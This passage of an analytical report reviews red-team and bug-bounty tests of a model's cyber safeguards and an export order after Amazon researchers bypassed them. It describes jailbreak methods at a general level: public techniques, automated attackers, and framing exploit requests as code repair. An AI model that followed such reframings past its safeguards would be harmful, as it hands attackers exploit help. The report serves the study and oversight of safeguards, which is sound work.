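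| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, launch version of the safeguards | 30 public jailbreak techniques; hours not given | No compliance with single harmful requests |

Most of the counted hours came from the public bounty, which Gray Swan ran with Anthropic. Participants could write the system prompt and use extra tools, including other AI models, as long as the guarded model did the essential reasoning. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. Participants couldn't connect highly automated attack programs to the model or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and Anthropic acknowledges that these restrictions limit its confidence in the result.

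One hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours is an average of one every 36 seconds. At that pace, the private bounty's 2,000 submissions would have taken about 20 hours. By the 3/*T* rule, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak puts the upper limit on their rate at one per 333 hours for the guarded Opus 4.8. For Fable 5 itself, 20 hours without one would give a much weaker limit of about one every seven hours.

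The guarded Opus 4.8 was a close substitute for Fable 5. It had the same classifier, and its probe used the same training data but read Opus 4.8's activity instead of Fable 5's. The two models may still react differently to an attack. A complicated disguise that confuses Opus 4.8 might make sense to Fable 5, in which case the public bounty would have missed a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5.

The substitution also matters for interpreting the most serious result from a private firm. Trajectory Labs used custom software and repeated attempts to get the guarded Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed the attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch configuration. The method didn't carry over to other tasks, so it wasn't universal. But the model behind Fable 5 is about ten times as good as Opus 4.8 at exploiting Firefox. If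 the same method had worked on Fable 5, it would have given an attacker a much more capable assistant, but the system card doesn't report that anyone tried it.

UK AISI and the unnamed partner both attacked the launch version, and their results seem to conflict. The partner sent single harmful requests, some plain and some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. UK AISI had a jailbreak for single questions within hours. The most likely explanation is that the partner reused methods Anthropic could have prepared for, while UK AISI's red team developed its own. Someone who saw only the partner's result would have greatly overestimated Fable 5's resistance to skilled attackers.

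UK AISI then extended its jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model uses tools. The attack sometimes got Fable 5 to take several malicious steps in a row but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long task. When Anthropic launched the model, the institute was still modifying the attack and thought the changes might make it succeed.

Anthropic's automated red-teamer, built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, provides the clearest comparison between models. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the short tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Some tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. The drop may overstate the improvement, because Anthropic had also trained the new classifiers on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers.

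### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic summarised these results twice within four days, first in its launch post and then in its response to the government, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The second summary made broader claims.

| | Launch post, 9 June | Statement, 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | A bug bounty of over 1,000 hours | "Thousands of hours in total" by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and internal teams |
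| Universal jailbreaks | None from the bounty; none from outside organisations on long tasks "so far", though UK AISI "has made progress towards one" | No tester has "yet" found one |
| Comparison | More resistant than Anthropic's earlier general-release models; the most robust of any model one partner tested | "Substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model" |

The published hours don't add up to "thousands". The public bounty accounts for roughly 1,000 and 10a Labs for 20. Trajectory Labs' ten days would add 80 for each person working eight hours a day, and UK AISI's first few days somewhat less per person. The rest would have to come from testers whose hours Anthropic didn't list separately, including its own staff and the US government. That is plausible, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards, but outsiders can't check it. The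 system card's section on these tests doesn't describe any safeguard test by the US government, so readers also can't tell what American testers tried.

Whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak depends on the kind of task. The launch post limited its claim about outside organisations to long tasks, where UK AISI had only partly succeeded. The statement dropped that limit and didn't mention the institute's progress. UK AISI's jailbreak worked on single questions in "domains like vulnerability discovery and exploitation", but the institute didn't publish the share of questions it unlocked. If that share was above three quarters, FAR.AI would call the jailbreak universal. The system card uses "universal" only for methods that unblock most or all cyber tasks, and by that definition the statement is defensible. But officials and customers who read the statement on 12 June would have learned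 more from the launch post.

"Any previously deployed model" covers the whole industry, but Anthropic names only its own models in its comparisons. One of them, Opus 4.6, had no safeguards that block cyber requests. The unnamed partner may have tested other companies' models, but Anthropic names only Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 among the models the partner tested. UK AISI tested other companies' models, but said its work on Fable 5 wasn't directly comparable with those tests, because it had adapted its methods to a new setting in a short time.

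UK AISI's earlier attack on GPT-5.5 offers some indirect support. The institute had a universal jailbreak of that model after six hours, and it worked on long tasks. After more than two days, the institute hadn't found one for Fable 5. Because of its warning, this comparison is only a hint. The published tests strongly support the claim that Fable 5's cyber safeguards were better than those of earlier general-release Claude models, but they don't establish that the safeguards were better than every other developer's.

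### From a bug report to an export order

A pseudonymous researcher known as Pliny shared supposed jailbreaks of Fable 5 after its launch. Anthropic replied that its other safeguards stay on when refusals fail. This correctly describes the system, but it doesn't establish whether any particular answer was dangerous. Judging that requires knowing how useful the answer was and which model wrote it. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a log entry separate from the answer. Copied text alone therefore can't show that Fable 5 produced it.

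The report that led to the suspension came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Its researchers got Fable 5 to point out security flaws by asking it to fix code, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon called administration officials about the findings on the evening of Thursday 11 June, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) recounts, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

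Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, and was told nothing specific about the threat. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump approved cutting off access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

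The formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to obtain an individual licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the order, which applied "until further notice". Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, who had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

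The order was an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs an export licence. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether an AI company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply.

### The government's case

According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter didn't give details of the national security concern, so the only source for the government's reasons is what officials said afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports one of the fuller accounts, a 13 June post by David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said the administration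 asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Sacks, and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

Sacks based his account on conversations with people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. Fortune (2026), which spoke to more than half a dozen people involved, also reports that the administration demanded a fix or a withdrawal. But the deadline was 90 minutes, and Anthropic didn't announce a repaired classifier until 30 June, so it could probably have complied only by withdrawing the model.

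Sacks also rejected the idea that the bypass was minor, arguing that a method that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. An administration official told Axios that the order applied to only one company because other models didn't reach the bar Mythos had set. The official said models at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could harden its own systems first. Another person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the bypass or pausing access.

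Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that issued the letter, defended it before a House committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done it, he pointed to CAISI. He said that no other department had done a review and that the law didn't require one for this kind of letter. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the executive order of 2 June on voluntary early access. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after Trump signed that order, and the White House didn't finalise the testing framework until August.

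There may have been another motive. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson said that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

The strongest argument for intervening doesn't depend on any of these disputed conversations. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people can easily jailbreak Fable 5, it could pose foreseeable risks large enough that governments would intervene if they came from another technology. On the evening of 11 June, officials knew that a competent company had got past the safeguards within about two days of launch, but they couldn't yet know what else the method would work on. Testers often demonstrate a bypass on mild requests, so a short pause to try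 it on more harmful ones would have been reasonable.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that the technique didn't give access to anything that needed protecting. In calls with officials, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, according to Politico's account in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). On 12 June the company said it had seen the technique identify a few simple, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

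Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested this claim on older and cheaper models. It says models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If these results are right, the Amazon technique gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic's draft severity scale puts a jailbreak that adds no capability at the lowest level.

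The 12 June statement left out the exploit code and mentioned only finding and fixing flaws, which is less sensitive. Anthropic doesn't want Fable 5 to write exploits, so this output was closer to what its safeguards are meant to stop than the statement suggested. But defenders also write such code to prove that a flaw is real and to check that a repair works. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that these "proofs of concept" were the main concern.

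The best outside support for Anthropic comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who has held two government advisory roles. Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her, but she published a detailed account under her own name, and the government published no technical analysis contradicting it.

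More than 100 security experts and technology executives also asked the government to lift the controls. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, they argued in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so. This is a weaker argument than Anthropic's own, because the company had advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model, and the Firefox results show a huge gap between it and Opus 4.8. The more important point is that the Amazon technique, as far as anyone has shown, didn't reach those capabilities.

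Outsiders still can't be certain of that. The policy institute CNAS writes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If the other companies found something worse, neither they nor the government has published it. On the published evidence, Anthropic was right about the severity of the bypass. A brief precautionary pause would have been defensible, but little in the record justifies keeping the model from every foreign user for 18 days.

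### The repair and its price

The government lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, after reviewing what the Commerce Department called "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The less guarded model returned first because its users were few and vetted. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 came back the next day.

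In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and that the answers that still get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. Whether they do matters because an attacker can keep trying. With an independent 1% chance per try, 100 tries would produce at least one answer about 63% of the time. The 99% figure also applies only to this one known technique. Anthropic didn't publish how many variations of it were tried or how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

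The repair fits Sacks's account of the dispute, in which officials wanted one bypass fixed. It does much less to address the broader worry that people can get past Fable 5's safeguards at all, because Anthropic itself expects more jailbreaks.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Many users had already complained about the launch version, whose safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic hasn't said how much that figure rose. The blocks had also complicated outside researchers' evaluations. When the safeguards fired, API users got a refusal unless they had arranged for Opus 4.8 to answer, so evaluators had to decide whether to count blocked tasks as failures or score a mixture of two models.

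The safeguards also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic that reaches the models through other companies' platforms. It says it doesn't train models on this data, records every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Stored traffic lets the company find attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests, which a classifier applied to a single conversation might miss. An attack spread over several months would partly escape this check. The company says the policy has hurt it with customers.

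Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for this praise. If its account is accurate, the praise seems at odds with Kessler's testimony, in which he named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks. The two are consistent if CAISI tested the original safeguards only after the order, or if officials thought that even very strong safeguards weren't enough for a model this capable. Neither CAISI's results nor the date of its tests is public.

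The settlement allows the Commerce Department to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to a clause quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The exact terms are secret, but Anthropic has said publicly that it will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff, and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

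### What the tests had foreseen

No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is publicly known. Anthropic knew of none on 30 June, while expert testers were still attacking the model. In July, FAR.AI found none among its 1,500 prepared attacks, and Trajectory Labs found none in 74 hours of testing the successor, Fable 5.1. These results suggest that a universal jailbreak isn't easy to find, but they can't rule out that somebody has found one and kept it secret.

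The pre-release tests had already revealed the kind of failure that occurred. UK AISI's first jailbreak covered questions about finding vulnerabilities, and ALICE had found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards in the same area. Anthropic had also told customers at launch that it didn't expect perfect robustness. Its more specific forecast was that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. In UK AISI's initial test, this held for long tasks, but for single questions the classifiers lasted a few hours.

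The published tests did not include the request that caused the trouble, which was to repair code. Anthropic's tasks were recognisably offensive, and most testers tried to complete them from start to finish. The results do not show how often a plain repair request would make Fable 5 reveal flaws or write a demonstration exploit. The tests also did not measure how quickly Anthropic could detect a new bypass, judge its severity and repair it, although the company's strategy relies on doing this before attackers can use a jailbreak at scale.

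The tests also couldn't show how the government would react. Anthropic had told officials several times about the planned release, and they hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company. But the two sides had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic considered a minor bypass normal after a launch, while the administration treated it as a reason to stop the launch, and more red-teaming wouldn't have resolved that disagreement.
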